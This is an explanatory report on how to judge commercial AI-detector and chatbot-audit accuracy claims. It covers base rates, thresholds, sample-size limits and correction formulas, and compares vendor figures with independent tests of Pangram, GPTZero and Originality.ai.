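# Judging commercial AI testing and detection claims in public debate

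## What are commercial AI testing claims, and how do they reach the public?

A commercial AI testing claim is a factual statement, usually with a number in it, from a company that sells tools or services for detecting AI output or evaluating AI systems (a testing vendor). Vendors may sell software that estimates whether a student wrote an essay, services that attack chatbots to find their weaknesses, or subscriptions that track false stories online. Their results usually reach the public as a headline figure, the single number used to report a test in a press release or news story, such as a detector being "98 percent accurate" or chatbots that "repeat false claims 33 percent of the time". Journalists, legislators and judges then have to decide how much to trust the number, and few of them can rerun the test.

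### Four kinds of claim

The most familiar claim is a seller's accuracy figure for its own detector. Pangram sells software that detects AI-written text. *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, by its staff Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026), reports that the product wrongly flags 0.0041 percent of human texts and misses 0.3396 percent of AI texts. Turnitin, whose software checks student work, puts the risk of a wrongful flag below 1 percent for documents that score above 20 percent AI in *What is AI writing detection?*. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, by University of Notre Dame researchers Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), collects more of these claims, including 99.76 percent average accuracy for the text detector GPTZero on its maker's own benchmark.

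A prevalence estimate is a claim about how much AI-made material exists somewhere. People make one by counting or by running a detector over a large collection. The British technology trade body techUK, for example, cites a 550 percent rise in deepfake videos online between 2019 and 2023. Academics make these estimates too, often with a vendor's tool. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran Pangram over newspaper articles, so any error in the detector carries over into the estimate. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), researchers addressed this problem by also running their openly available detector over web pages from an earlier control period and assuming every flag was a mistake. They checked that assumption with Pangram 4, which flagged only 2 of 20,100 control pages.

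Vendors also score other companies' AI. For example, the news-rating company NewsGuard audits chatbots for false claims, and security firms report how often their prompts get a model to give harmful help. The AI's developer may have had no part in the test and may dispute the result.

Lastly, some companies pay a laboratory to test or certify their product, then advertise the result. Awards and analysts' rankings look much the same on a web page. For example, Colman's *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes*, an article by the head of the detector seller Reality Defender, appears below a banner announcing that the research firm Gartner has named the company a "Market Shaper". Readers can't tell from such a badge whether it is based on a measurement or an analyst's opinion.

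### How a detector reaches a verdict

Most detectors are classifiers. A developer collects many examples of known origin, some human-made and some AI-made, and adjusts a program until its output separates the two groups. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, cites classifiers trained on known deepfakes, which are images, video or sound made or altered with AI to misrepresent a person or thing. The program may pick up on features a reader wouldn't notice. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, described the process in Gizmodo's *How Much Should You Trust AI Detection Tools?* as adding up "hundreds of small, weak signals". Jon Gillham, head of the rival Originality.ai, conceded in the same article that such a system remains something of a black box.

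The software first cuts a new text into pieces. Turnitin uses overlapping segments, according to *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, a University of Wisconsin-Superior guide for instructors. It scores each segment for how likely it is that AI wrote it, and instructors see the average. Pangram (2026) describes a similar process for version 3.1 of its model, which gives each window of text a score between 0 and 1 and one of four labels (human-written, light assistance, moderate assistance or AI-generated). Image and audio detectors also produce a score, but they analyze pixels or sound instead of words.

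A detector's score becomes a verdict only when someone picks a threshold, the score above which the detector reports an item as AI-made. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more people. Karr and colleagues used 0.5. Turnitin shows an asterisk instead of a percentage for results from 1 to 19 percent because it considers low scores too prone to error. In *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of software that looks for AI-made ideas in long texts, the researchers chose to accept a 1 percent error rate on human documents of the kind they tested. They ran their detectors on 80,000 of these documents and set the threshold so that 1 percent were wrongly flagged.

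Testers must also decide how to classify text that mixes human and AI writing. Pangram 4 returns three fractions for a text: AI-written, AI-assisted and human. *IdeaLens* followed Pangram's technical report and classified a text as AI when the AI-written fraction plus half the AI-assisted fraction reached 0.5. By that rule, a document that is 30 percent AI-written and 50 percent AI-assisted scores 0.55 and counts as AI. If the assisted fraction were left out, it would score 0.30 and count as human. Rules like this are one reason two good detectors can disagree. The newspaper researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero gave the opposite verdict on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled AI.

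A false positive is a human-made item that a detector flags as AI-made, and the false positive rate is the share of human-made items flagged this way. A false negative is an AI-made item that the detector misses, and the false negative rate is the share of AI-made items missed. The test set is the collection of items used to measure these errors. The base rate is the share of items in the tested population that are AI-made. It matters because the same detector will produce more wrongful accusations for each correct one in a class where hardly anyone cheats than in a class where most students do.

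A test set is useful only if somebody knows where its items came from, and that has become harder to guarantee. Karr and colleagues ran 306 abstracts of scholarly papers from 2013 to 2015, before the current text generators existed, through Pangram and GPTZero, and neither flagged any. Of 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9 percent and GPTZero 8.9 percent. Some of the later abstracts were probably written with AI, so nobody can tell how many of the flags were mistakes. Even more can go wrong with images and video. *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, identifies 18 factors that affect a detector's accuracy.

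### How an audit of a chatbot works

An auditor writes a list of prompts, sends them to the chatbot and collects the responses. A grader, which may be a person or a program, decides whether each response counts as a failure. If 99 of 300 responses fail, the headline figure is 33 percent. Red teaming, which Ofcom describes as a type of evaluation for finding a model's vulnerabilities, follows the same basic steps, with testers acting as attackers. Its usual result is an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts at them, that led to a response the grader judged harmful.

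The percentage is easy to calculate, but it depends on the testers' choices. They decide whether the prompts lead the chatbot towards a false claim or ask about it neutrally, and whether a refusal to answer counts as a pass. The percentage therefore describes results for one list of prompts under one set of grading rules, and could differ greatly from what ordinary users see.

The grader can also be wrong. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an academic audit of whether AI search engines cite AI-written pages, tested two candidate detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, before the grading. Neither made an error on 200 human-written texts or on a further set of texts from recent AI models. The test was a sensible precaution, but it was small. A detector that wrongly flags one human text in a hundred would still make no mistakes on 200 of them about 13 percent of the time.

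### Who sells the tests, and who buys them

The best public description of part of this trade is a UK government study of the market for deepfake detection. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned it in late 2024 from a firm called PUBLIC, which reviewed the literature, spoke with experts and mapped providers. DSIT's *Deepfake detection technology*, published on 26 March 2026, calls the market "nascent". According to the business news site CoinGeek, the study identified 59 independent providers worldwide as of 2025, including 23 with headquarters in the United States and seven in the UK. Their average total funding was £25 million. A trade publication's summary, Biometric Update's *UK deepfake detection report forecasts continued growth for sector*, adds that the number of providers had grown by nearly 380 percent since 2017 and that 83 percent of them are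 micro or small enterprises. If 59 is the end point of that growth, it started from about a dozen firms. With so many small companies, a few well-funded ones probably account for much of the £25 million average.

The study found that vendors' figures are hard to compare because of "variability in accuracy metrics and testing datasets", as quoted by Biometric Update. One vendor might publish the share of fakes it catches, while another publishes the share of all its verdicts that are right. They might also test on different material, such as clips from their own laboratory or clips from social media. Even if both figures are true, a buyer cannot tell from them which product is better. In *Deepfake Detection in the UK* (2026), the picture-industry association CEPIC also draws on the study to warn that accuracy often drops significantly outside controlled tests.

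Buyers of deepfake detection include banks, identity-checking services, online platforms and police forces. Text detectors have different customers, such as universities, which use Turnitin. The journal PNAS Nexus lists Pangram among the tools it uses to assess submissions, according to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). Pangram also has arrangements with the newsletter platform Substack and with NewsGuard, as Columbia Journalism Review reported, so one testing vendor can be another's customer. Firms that secure AI systems, some of which do red teaming, form a related market. A 2025 count found 66 of these firms in the UK and a 2026 count found 111, according to the UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market*.

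Text-detector sellers now also compete with general-purpose AI. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested leading models by asking them whether a person or an AI had written a text. On prose, the best models reached 98 to 99 percent accuracy, compared with 98 percent for the commercial detector Pangram 4.1. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. A company that charges much more for similar accuracy has good reason to publicise even small differences in accuracy that favour its product.

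### From company report to official document

A headline figure usually starts in a company's report or blog post. The company may offer it to one news outlet as an exclusive, which leaves the reporter little time to find a second opinion. Other outlets then repeat the figure from the first story, often without explaining how the company produced it. A trade body's briefing or a government paper can then cite it as background.

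News coverage can leave out important parts of a company's test results. The Decoder, a technology news site, ran a headline saying that the AI detector Pangram 4 makes only one mistake per 24,000 documents. The article attributed this figure to the company's own benchmarks, but the figure is only the false positive rate, which measures how often the detector flags human writing as AI-written. According to the same company figures, the detector also misses about one in 300 AI-written texts.

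Accuracy figures can also keep circulating after the product version they describe has been replaced. Karr and colleagues trace the claim of 99.98 percent accuracy to the announcement of Pangram 3.0, where it referred to AI-generated text. Gizmodo repeated it as the company's claim after version 4 had come out, without saying which version it described. Gizmodo's article also says in passing, without a source, that bots wrote half the published text on the internet. A reader could easily take both numbers as settled facts.

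Official use is the last step in how these claims reach the public, and it can return a figure to the government that first published it. The UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public* projected eight million deepfakes for 2025. Colman's marketing article then used the figure as supporting evidence, and a later UK government case study presented the projection as something that had happened.

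### Why people want the figures

It is still reasonable to ask a vendor for an accuracy figure, since the people asking often have very little time. Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the UK's Electoral Commission, pointed to a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw and call the vote off. The commission is developing a system to warn candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours of posting (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). Yet in December ministers rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians, arguing that there is no reliable way of telling what is real (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). The two positions are compatible because a mistaken warning to a candidate leads only to a few phone calls, while a legal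 ban needs firmer proof, but both require somebody to know how often the detector errs.

Public bodies have only begun to provide independent evidence of how well deepfake detectors work. In February 2026 the UK government announced a framework for testing detectors against real threats, which it called a world first. Biometric Update compared the plan to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's existing tests of software that estimates age from a face. Those tests give buyers of age-estimation software a source of information other than the seller, which buyers of deepfake detectors have mostly lacked.

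Secrecy and cost make it hard for outsiders to do the testing themselves. University of Chicago researchers observed in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) that sellers' accuracy claims are difficult to verify because the data and methods are proprietary. The web researchers could afford to run Pangram 4 only on a subsample; at the list price of five cents per 100 words, testing their 20,100 control pages, capped at 750 words each, would cost up to about $7,500. Makers can also update their detectors without notice, so the research group Epoch AI tied its results to the versions available in June 2026.

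## What does a headline accuracy figure leave out?

A detector's accuracy is the share of test items that it labels correctly. A teacher holding a flagged essay needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. That probability can be far from the accuracy figure because it depends on what share of the essays being checked are AI-written, which the seller cannot know.

### From accuracy to precision

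Take an invented detector that is right 98 percent of the time on AI-written texts and 98 percent of the time on human ones. Its false positive rate and false negative rate are both 2 percent. Someone runs it on 10,000 texts, half of them AI-written. It flags 4,900 of the 5,000 AI texts and, wrongly, 100 of the 5,000 human ones. Precision, the share of flagged items that really are AI-made, is 4,900 out of 5,000, or 98 percent. The same detector does much worse when AI texts are rarer:

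| Base rate | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,900 of 5,000 | 100 of 5,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 980 of 1,000 | 180 of 9,000 | 84% |
| 2% | 196 of 200 | 196 of 9,800 | 50% |

When 2 percent of essays are AI-written, a flag is as likely to be wrong as right. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives a more extreme example, using an imaginary detector that is right 95 percent of the time. The share of its flags that are correct falls from 95 percent when half the essays are AI-written to about 16 percent when one in a hundred is.

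Sellers have used this arithmetic against each other. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, put the false positive rate of their rival Originality.ai at 9.24 percent on Pangram's benchmark. They argued that because people write most documents in most settings, most of the documents such a detector flags would be human-written. That holds when fewer than about 8 percent of documents are AI-written, which was a fair assumption for many uses in early 2024 but is a worse one now. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. At that base rate, most flags from even a detector with a 9 percent false positive rate would be correct.

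The general formula is Bayes' rule. Write b for the base rate, s for the share of AI texts that the detector flags (one minus the false negative rate) and f for the false positive rate. Then:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all texts that are AI-written and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are human-written and flagged. For the 10 percent row of the table, this gives 0.098 / (0.098 + 0.018), or 84 percent.

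A quicker method uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the detector flags AI-written texts than human-written ones. Here it is 0.98 / 0.02, or 49. Multiplying the base rate, expressed as odds, by this ratio gives the odds that a flagged text is AI-written. A base rate of 2 percent is odds of 1 to 49, which become even after a flag. At 10 percent, the odds start at 1 to 9 and end at 49 to 9, which is 84 percent again.

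The likelihood ratio does not change with the base rate, as *Likelihood ratios*, an article for clinicians, points out about medical tests. Readers can therefore combine it with their own starting estimate, which for a single case need not be the base rate of the whole class. A teacher who watched a student draft the essay, for example, would reasonably start lower. But the ratio of 49 is an average over all flags, and a text that only just crosses the threshold is usually weaker evidence than one far above it. The ratio can also change with the kind of text.

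None of this applies directly to the score a detector displays for a single essay. If the software shows "98% AI-generated", the number might be a rescaled model score, a percentile, or the share of sentences that look AI-written. Schnell lists several such possibilities. A reader would need to know what base rate the developer assumed to interpret the score as the probability that AI wrote the essay.

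### The threshold and the two errors

"Accuracy" on a test set that is half human and half AI is just the average of the two success rates. It can therefore stay the same while a higher threshold swaps false positives for false negatives. Here is the invented detector at three thresholds, with numbers chosen so that the accuracy never changes:

| Threshold | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy, half-and-half test | Precision at a 2% base rate |
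|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1% | 3.9% | 98% | 95% |
| Middle | 2% | 2% | 98% | 50% |
| Low | 3.9% | 0.1% | 98% | 34% |

Among 9,800 human texts, the high threshold produces about 10 wrongful flags and the low one about 382. A press release could describe all three as "98 percent accurate". Accuracy is even less useful when the test set is lopsided. If only 2 percent of the texts are AI-written, a program that never flags anything is also 98 percent accurate.

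A better detector can reduce both errors at once, but only up to a point. Schnell imagines a perfect detector that knows how likely a person and an AI each are to write any given text. It would still make mistakes on texts that either could have written. When both sources are equally common, its lowest possible average error is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV (total variation) measures how far apart the two sources are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. An average error of 2 percent thus requires a TV of at least 0.96. Changing the threshold doesn't separate the sources any further, though a longer text may, because it can contain more evidence.

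The choice of threshold matters more for some commercial detectors than for others, and the same threshold does not appear to be equivalent across products. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the University of Chicago study, first gave each detector the threshold that worked best for each genre in the study's own test set. With these thresholds, Originality.ai missed at most 4.4 percent of the texts by the AI model Claude Opus 4 in any genre. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it missed 37 percent. GPTZero's false positive rate, by contrast, was 0.71 percent at every threshold the researchers tried from 0.1 to 0.9.

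The Chicago researchers propose a "policy cap". The buyer decides what false positive rate is tolerable, say 0.5 percent, adjusts each detector to stay below it, and compares how many AI texts each one misses. This is a fairer comparison than accuracy because it starts from the buyer's own view of how harmful a false accusation is. It requires enough human-written texts to check that each detector stays below the cap.

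### Many checks on one person

Error rates usually refer to a single text, but people rarely submit just one. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human essays, and an honest student hands in ten. If an error on one essay doesn't change the chance of an error on another, the chance that all ten pass is 0.99^10, or about 90.4 percent. About one in ten such students would therefore be falsely flagged at least once.

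The errors may well be related, since the same person wrote all ten essays. If a student's style sets off the detector, the false flags will cluster on that student. In the extreme case, the detector gets either all of a student's essays wrong or none. Among 1,000 honest students, it would still produce about 100 false flags, but they would fall on 10 students instead of about 96. Each of the 10 would face ten flags, and a disciplinary panel might easily treat these as ten separate pieces of evidence, even though the student's style caused them all.

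In some real data, a detector's errors on essays by the same person are close to independent. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran detectors on applications to an American master's program, each with at least five essays. They treated flags on essays from before ChatGPT as errors. If Pangram's "mixed" label counts as a flag, Pangram flagged 1.4 percent of essays and 6.3 percent of applicants in 2020. Independent errors on five essays would have affected 6.8 percent of applicants. In 2022 it flagged 2.8 percent of essays and 11.9 percent of applicants, compared with 13.2 percent of applicants if errors were independent. Errors may have clustered slightly within applicants, but the rate per person was still more than four times the rate per essay in both years.

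### How many texts a test needs

Every test set is a sample, and another sample from the same source would give a slightly different result. This matters most for very low error rates. Suppose a tester runs a detector on 300 human texts and sees no false positives. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The result therefore makes rates above about 1 percent hard to believe, but it is compatible with 0.5 percent, 0.1 percent, or zero.

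If something never happens in n trials, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods article for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding from "zero events" that a treatment is harmless.

A claim of one false positive in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 human texts without a single flag. One flag raises the requirement to about 47,000. Few outside tests are anywhere near that size:

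- The clean result on 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* leaves room for a true rate of up to 1.5 percent.
- The 306 older abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested, also without a flag, leave room for a rate of about 1 percent.
- For *Frontier models need only one text*, the researchers used 9,687 human documents. Pangram 4.1 flagged none, which rules out rates above about one in 3,200. The general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, and the researchers sensibly declined to rank the models on so few errors.

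The Chicago study has the same limit. Its strictest policy cap is one false positive in 10,000, but it had only 1,992 human-written passages. In a sample that small, a detector meets the cap only if it flags none of them, and that result supports only an upper bound of about 0.15 percent, 15 times the cap. The study is good evidence that some detectors have low error rates, but it can't establish a rate as low as one in 10,000.

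### Why related prompts count for less

The arithmetic so far assumes that each test item adds new information, which is often untrue of chatbot tests. In the audit where a chatbot fails on 99 of 300 prompts, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way if the prompts are unrelated. But suppose the auditors took 30 false claims and worded each one ten ways. A chatbot that repeats a claim under one wording will probably repeat it under most of the others. The audit would then cover only 30 subjects, and the extra wordings would reveal little about how the chatbot handles other false claims.

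Kish's design effect, a formula from survey research, measures the loss. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites it in arguing that testers should not count repeated prompts as separate observations. The formula is 1 + ρ × (n − 1), where n is the number of items in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten wordings per claim and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 300 prompts then give about as much information as 55 unrelated ones (300 ÷ 5.5), and the margin of error grows from 5 points to about 12. If ρ is 1, they give only as much information as 30.

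Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how grouped questions affected the precision of real tests of models from the AI developer Anthropic. One was DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for the groups made the standard error, the usual measure of a result's uncertainty, about three times as large, so DROP was about as precise as a test with a ninth as many unrelated questions. The standard error nearly doubled for a mathematics test that repeats the same problems in many languages, but rose by only 10 percent for another reading test. A reader therefore can't guess the correction from the number of questions alone. Miller recommends publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions.

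The standard formula for error bars is also unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, because it relies on an approximation that works only for large samples. Comparisons between models based on a few dozen prompts deserve particular suspicion. Asking a chatbot the same question many times doesn't make the test larger for this purpose, although repeated attempts matter for other reasons when the tester is imitating an attacker.

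Detectors' mistakes can also cluster. In the web study, false positives were concentrated on particular websites, apparently because page templates set off the detector. A test on a thousand pages from ten sites would therefore be much weaker than one on a thousand pages from a thousand sites.

### Correcting a prevalence estimate

Prevalence estimates inherit the detector's errors, but if the tester knows both error rates, simple algebra recovers the true share:

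true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the invented detector, with both error rates at 2 percent, flags 1,160 of 10,000 news articles, or 11.6 percent. The formula estimates the share written by AI as (0.116 − 0.02) / 0.96, or 10 percent. This matches the second row of the first table, where 1,000 AI texts and 9,000 human ones produced 1,160 flags.

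Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers the share from 5.3 percent to 2.4 percent, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. A small validation test can make a prevalence estimate almost useless even when the main survey is large.

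A more serious problem arises when the error rates come from a different population. In the example of the 11.6 percent of news articles, suppose the seller measured its 2 percent false positive rate on student essays. If the detector's real rate on news is 10 percent, perhaps because agency reports are formulaic, the true share is 1.8 percent, not 10 percent. If the real rate were 12 percent, entering it would give a negative share. Edwards and colleagues treat such an impossible result as a sign that the error rates don't fit the data, but many wrong rates, including the 2 percent here, give answers that look reasonable.

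The web study shows how large the gap can be in practice. The researchers set the threshold of an openly available Pangram model so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of human texts in standard test collections. On the study's control pages, which date from before 2022, the model flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the bilingual ones. If someone corrected the 28.5 percent figure using the 1 percent error rate and the study's estimate that the model catches 72.5 percent of fully AI-generated English text, the result would rise to about 38 percent, even though the pages contain essentially no AI text. The researchers instead corrected their results using the rates from the control pages, separately for different kinds of page.

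They also had to be careful about false negatives. One of their test collections came from the same source as the model's training data, and including it raised the share of AI text the model appeared to catch from 72.5 to 89.9 percent. Using the higher number would have understated the amount of AI text on the web by roughly a fifth.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to chatbot audits in which another AI acts as grader, using the grader's error rates in place of the detector's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about using it with weak graders. The formula divides by one minus the sum of the two error rates, so if they add up to 80 percent, it divides by 0.2 and multiplies any error in the numerator by five. A correction that uses error rates measured on the wrong material can then be less accurate than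 the raw score.

### What should stand beside the figure

A reader needs the two error rates separately, with the number of human and AI items behind each. The following details belong with them:

- the test set, including the type, length and language of the items, how the testers knew their origin, and whether the developer had trained the product on similar material
- the date of the test and the exact product version
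- the threshold, and whether the testers chose it before or after they saw the results
- what the testers did with "mixed" and "uncertain" results

The treatment of uncertain verdicts is easy to overlook and can change a headline figure considerably. Suppose a detector receives 1,000 texts, gives a verdict on 900, gets 882 right and calls the other 100 uncertain. It is 98 percent accurate on the texts it judged, but it correctly labelled only 88 percent of the texts it received. Both figures are true, and a seller will naturally prefer to quote the first.

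Whether to count "mixed" results depends on what the test is meant to find. Someone who asks an AI to fix the grammar and someone who asks it for a full draft have both used AI, but a school may permit one and forbid the other. Isley and colleagues counted only texts that GPTZero labelled "AI" with high confidence, and found that 56 percent of applicants in 2025 had submitted at least one such essay. Including "mixed" labels and dropping the confidence requirement would have raised that figure to 76 percent. It would also have raised the share of 2020 essays wrongly flagged from 0.1 to 1.4 percent, which is a good reason for the stricter count.

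Differences in definition can affect comparisons between products. *Frontier models need only one text* tested detectors on four combinations of human and AI ideas and prose. Pangram's definition of AI-edited text didn't match the researchers' definition for human ideas in AI prose, so they left that combination out of Pangram's score. Pangram's 98 percent average therefore covers three kinds of text, while the rival models' averages cover four.

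## Do AI detectors perform as their sellers say when others test them?

The best text detectors come close to the accuracy their sellers claim on English text written entirely by AI. They are much less reliable on human writing reworked by AI, disguised AI writing, and text in some languages other than English. Detectors for images, audio and video also tend to be less accurate outside the laboratory.

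Pangram claims that its text detector is 99.98 percent accurate, and GPTZero claims 99.39 percent for its own. Outsiders have since tested both products, so these claims can be compared with independent results. Karr and colleagues, who collected such claims between December 2025 and May 2026, traced both figures to tests that the companies ran themselves. The two figures measure different things. Pangram's covers only AI-generated text, so it implies a false negative rate of 0.02 percent, or one miss in 5,000. GPTZero's is the overall accuracy of version 4.1b, taken from the company's peer-reviewed paper on its own detector. GPTZero also advertises a false positive rate of 0.08 percent for the later version 4.3b.

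### The failures of 2023

Detectors got a bad reputation in their first year of wide use. In January 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a free classifier. By the company's own count, it caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written text. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July, citing low accuracy.

Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61 percent of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors of the time relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard it is to predict each next word, and treated predictable text as machine-made. People writing in a second language often produce such text because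 they use common words in common orders.

The same year, Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools, including Turnitin's, and none reached 80 percent accuracy. They concluded that the tools were "neither accurate nor reliable", a phrase critics still quote. That was a fair verdict on those products, but most of them have changed since. Pangram was not among the 14, according to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*.

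### English text that an AI wrote from start to finish

The most detailed recent audit is the University of Chicago's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. Its 1,992 human passages date from before 2020 and cover six genres, from restaurant reviews to novels. Four AI models each wrote a counterpart of similar length to every passage. The researchers ran everything through Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free detector based on the RoBERTa model and trained on the output of GPT-2, a much older text generator.

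Three other groups have tested some of the same products:

- Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. It compared them with 297 pieces that three recent AI models wrote from simple prompts such as a request for a short story about a lost dog.
- Karr and colleagues used abstracts of scholarly papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. For each paper, they also had the AI model Gemini 3 Flash write a new abstract from the body of the article.
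- Isley and colleagues used real application essays of 250 to 500 words, with those from 2020 to 2022 as the control. The last of those deadlines fell one day after ChatGPT's release.

The table shows the share of human texts each detector wrongly flagged and the share of wholly AI-written texts it missed. Ranges run from the best to the worst result across AI models, periods or years.

| Test | Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
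|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago audit, threshold 0.5 | Human text flagged | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| | AI text missed | 1.3–2.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 2.7–37.3% |
| Epoch AI, simple prompts | Human text flagged | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| | AI text missed | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Karr and colleagues | Human text flagged (2013–15) | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| | AI text missed | 2.6–2.7% | 14.9–15.7% | not tested |
| Isley and colleagues, strict labels | Human text flagged (2020–22) | 0.0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | not tested |

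Outside tests support Pangram's claim that it rarely flags human writing. Four outside groups, using different kinds of text, found false positive rates of 0.1 percent or less. The larger test in *Frontier models need only one text*, described earlier, is consistent with their results. But none of these tests is big enough to confirm the company's own figure.

The 99.98 percent figure, for version 3.0, has less support. Karr and colleagues tested the slightly newer version 3.2, which missed about 17 of the 642 abstracts that Gemini had written from scratch. At the advertised rate of one miss in 5,000, it would probably have missed none. Catching 97 percent is still a good result, and the abstracts may have been harder to detect because they are short.

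GPTZero's 99.39 percent accuracy figure is roughly right in one test and too high in another. On the Chicago texts, its accuracy on an even mix of human and AI passages works out to between 98.2 and 99.5 percent, depending on which AI model wrote them. On the scholarly abstracts, it is about 92 percent, because GPTZero missed roughly one in seven of the new abstracts. Its false positive rate in the Chicago audit was about nine times the 0.08 percent the company advertises for a later version. However, Epoch AI found no false positives in June 2026.

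The Chicago audit's headline finding that Pangram has error rates near zero calls for caution, because it relies on the genre-specific thresholds described earlier, which the researchers fitted to the same texts it was tested on. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. A school or publisher could not find such thresholds in advance. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, GPTZero missed fewer AI passages than Pangram for three of the four AI models, but it also flagged 14 human passages where Pangram flagged none. Which product is better at that threshold depends on how much the buyer minds false accusations.

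The free detector performed very poorly. Even at its best thresholds, it flagged between 31 and 78 percent of human passages, depending on the genre. A free tool that flags the US Constitution is therefore evidence only about that tool, and doesn't show that all detectors fail.

Detectors' accuracy also depends on the length of the passage. The Chicago researchers ran a separate test on passages of fewer than 50 words, such as a short product review. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5 percent of the human-written passages, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3 percent. Of the blog snippets written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Pangram missed 3 percent and GPTZero 14 percent. Originality.ai gave no score for some passages because they were too short, which is arguably the most responsible way to handle them.

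### How strict labels keep the error rates low

The low false positive rates for the admissions essays depend on Isley and colleagues' strict rule of counting only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" labels. They chose this rule after looking at the control years. Under it, between 0.5 and 1.4 percent of applicants in those years had at least one essay wrongly flagged. If they had also counted "mixed" essays and ignored the confidence level, the range would have been 4.7 to 6.8 percent.

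Pangram's results depended even more on this choice. Its "AI" label alone flagged at most 0.5 percent of applicants in any control year, but counting "mixed" as well raised the 2022 figure to the 11.9 percent given earlier. An admissions office that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating is using the software as a much less reliable test than the one advertised.

The two products disagree even under strict labels. Pangram's "AI" label flagged 46 percent of 2025 applicants as having submitted an AI-written essay, ten percentage points fewer than GPTZero's strict rule. False positives are too rare to explain the gap. More likely, Pangram missed some AI essays or labeled them "mixed". The researchers couldn't tell which, because nobody knows how the applicants wrote their essays. Their study therefore provides no evidence on false negatives, though its evidence on false positives is strong.

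Cleaning the files also changed some of the detector's results. The essays arrived as documents with headers, formatting marks and sometimes the essay question itself. The researchers removed this material and checked that the applicants' words were unchanged. The detector's label changed on 1,015 essays, or 2.7 percent of the total, and 865 of those went from AI to non-AI. Some of the 865 may have been AI-written, but their share of the total is many times larger than the false positive rate on clean text. Vendors and researchers usually test clean text, so a teacher who uploads a whole file, cover page included, may not get the same performance.

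### Edited and mixed text

Many people who use AI write something themselves and have a chatbot improve it, or go back and forth with the chatbot as they write. Detectors' advertised accuracy figures are least helpful for this mixed text, partly because people disagree about whether it should count as AI-written.

Karr and colleagues had Gemini rewrite each human abstract "to sound better and more human-like", with at least some changes. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the rewritten abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80 percent of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent, respectively. The researchers describe the changes as light edits that represent the kind of help many universities allow, and conclude that honest students run a serious risk.

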